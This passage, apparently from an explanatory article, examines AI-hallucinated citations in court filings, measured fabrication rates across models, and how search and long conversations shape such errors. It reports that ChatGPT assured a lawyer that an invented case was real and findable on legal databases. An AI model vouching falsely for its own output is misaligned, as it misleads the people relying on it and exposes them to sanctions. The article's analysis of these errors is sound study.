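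His explanation is reasonable, but the count depends on more than the models. If $U$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $e$ the share in which the AI makes an error, $m$ the share of those errors that lawyers miss and $d$ the share of the missed errors that a court discusses in a decision, the number of recorded cases is

$$N = U \times e \times m \times d$$

A fall in $N$ could mean that models make fewer errors, that lawyers check more carefully, or that judges no longer comment on the errors. Some decisions come long after the filing, so the latest figures may rise.

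Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* is limited mainly to decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It does not count every false citation, and one decision can cover dozens of them.

The penalties in 2026 varied widely:

- A federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months and imposed monetary sanctions, in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026).
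- A New York judge ended a lawyer's case and later ordered him to pay nearly 39,000 dollars to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- A Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed sanctions of 3,000 dollars on only two of them, as reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.
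- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

Courts have little reason to collect the evidence that a mechanistic explanation needs. In the immigration case, the two lawyers blamed typing errors before conceding that AI was probably the source, and the judges did not identify a tool. The judges considered the question of AI use mostly irrelevant, because a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations. They cared about honesty, and suggested that a prompt admission might have led to lighter sanctions.

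The same case shows that a repeated error can have more than one possible cause. The nonexistent "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" appears in two of the firm's briefs for different clients. An AI tool may have invented the citation twice, or someone may have copied it from one brief into the other. Only the second brief's drafting history could show which happened.

### Fabrication rates across models

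Recorded incidents leave out the false references that people catch, so researchers also measure what models produce before anyone checks it. Naser asked ten models for references in four academic fields and collected 69,557. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, requested in batches of 10, 20 or 30, and extracted about 332,000.

Naser found false references at rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, and Xu and colleagues at rates from 14.2% to 94.9%. The figure for a given model depends heavily on the study and the matching rule:

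| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, strict match | Naser, looser match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | – | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 48.8% | 19.2% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is especially relevant because Lindsey and colleagues traced that model. The looser figure is probably the better estimate of how often it invents a reference, since 71 of the 75 references Naser checked that passed only the looser test were genuine. Even so, roughly one in five of Haiku's references had no close match. Haiku also supplied about as many references as most of the other models, so any tendency to abstain did not stop it from answering. Nobody has measured its known-answer features on these requests.

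Haiku's best-known error, listing the ImageNet paper under Karpathy's name, would not count as false in either study. Xu and colleagues compared only titles. Naser gave up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted 80 or more as a confirmed match. With the correct year, Haiku's reference would score exactly 80. The reference in *Concord* would fail both tests because its title is false. The rates in these studies therefore describe different errors from those the Karpathy graph helps to explain.

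Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones. Of the references that failed his strict test, 58.3% were probably real, 31% resembled a real work less closely, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. This fits the half-remembered citations in *Mata*. But academic titles often reuse the same words, so an invented title can resemble a real one by chance. Some of the 31% are therefore probably inventions.

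In both studies, models did worse on recent work. The models Naser tested gave false references 74.1% of the time when he asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work. In Xu and colleagues' study, the rate rose from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Recent papers appear less often in training data, or not at all, so the models presumably lacked the facts. The reason they didn't abstain is less clear, but Xu and colleagues demanded a fixed number of references in a fixed format, which may have discouraged it.

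One of their results has a simpler explanation. Every reference Grok 4 gave in artificial intelligence was false, and it had assembled most of them from parts of the example papers in the prompt. An investigator who hadn't seen the prompt might have mistaken these for false memories.

None of these models is among today's best, so the rates can't be applied to current products. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a reference outright, although its references consistently had wrong authors, extra words or invalid DOIs.

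### When the model can search

The prompts traced in Haiku each involved one question, one answer and no tools. Many assistants now search before answering. The model writes a query, receives pages, selects which to use and cites a source for each claim, and an error can begin at any of these steps.

A search tool that retrieves records from a scholarly database can largely prevent a model from inventing references. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, reports that even early academic tools of this kind did not fabricate references, and that their remaining errors usually came from the database. General web search is riskier because the web already contains false references. If a model accurately copies one of these, it is repeating someone else's error, and its abstention features explain little about the mistake.

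Xu and colleagues found that turning on web search had no consistent effect on the rate of false references. They turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. Their prompts also required up to 30 references at once, and a model that found only some of them might have filled the rest of the list from memory.

Search also changes the kind of error. The Ninth Circuit cites a study in which two legal research tools with access to real cases hallucinated in 17% and 33% of their answers to queries run in 2024. These figures include inaccurate statements as well as invented ones. The tools commonly misstated what a court had decided, presented a party's rejected argument as the court's ruling, or failed to account for which courts had authority over others.

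Lawyers' filings seem to be changing in the same direction. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Ninth Circuit judges think such errors may prove more dangerous than invented cases, because noticing them requires reading the source.

In these cases, the model was usually right to attempt an answer, since the relevant decision was available to it. The errors concern how it read the text and connected a claim to it. The citation-marker circuit that van Dort and Heuss found in Llama is closer to this problem than Haiku's features for declining to answer.

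Retrieved text could still affect whether a model abstains. When Fu and colleagues placed incorrect but related sentences before trivia questions, their Qwen model became more confident that it could answer. Search results that are on topic but lack the answer might have the same effect.

People can also encounter a hallucination without choosing to use a chatbot. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a British prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). To explain the error, an investigator would need to know what the search engine retrieved and whether any of it mentioned the supposed precedent.

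### When the conversation is long

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its prompt. By the time Schwartz wrote "show me more cases", ChatGPT was continuing a text that already contained invented cases, and his request implied that he wanted more like them. A trace of the later cases might mainly show the model extending a pattern. Researchers would have to trace the first invented case to learn how the pattern began.

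Earlier answers can also affect a model's check of its own work. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, apparently in the same conversation, because he also asked about "the other cases you provided". ChatGPT replied that the case existed and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Haiku, by contrast, backed away from its answer when someone asked whether it was sure about Karpathy's paper.

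Many differences between the two models could explain this, but so could the context. ChatGPT had already produced a summary or excerpt of "Varghese", so it may have treated the name as familiar because it appeared earlier in the conversation. Asking the same question in a new conversation would test this. If ChatGPT then expressed doubt, its earlier text had probably influenced the first reply.

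A new conversation would not make the check reliable, though. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to judge 100 references one at a time, half of them valid, with search and step-by-step reasoning turned on. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The references came from published papers, so human readers had already missed the false ones, which may have been unusually convincing.

When an incident involves search or a long conversation, investigators should start by reading the queries, retrieved pages and earlier turns in the log to find where the false statement first appears. If it was in a retrieved page, they need to explain why the model relied on that page. If it appears in nothing the model received, they can replay the conversation to that point and trace the token where the error began.
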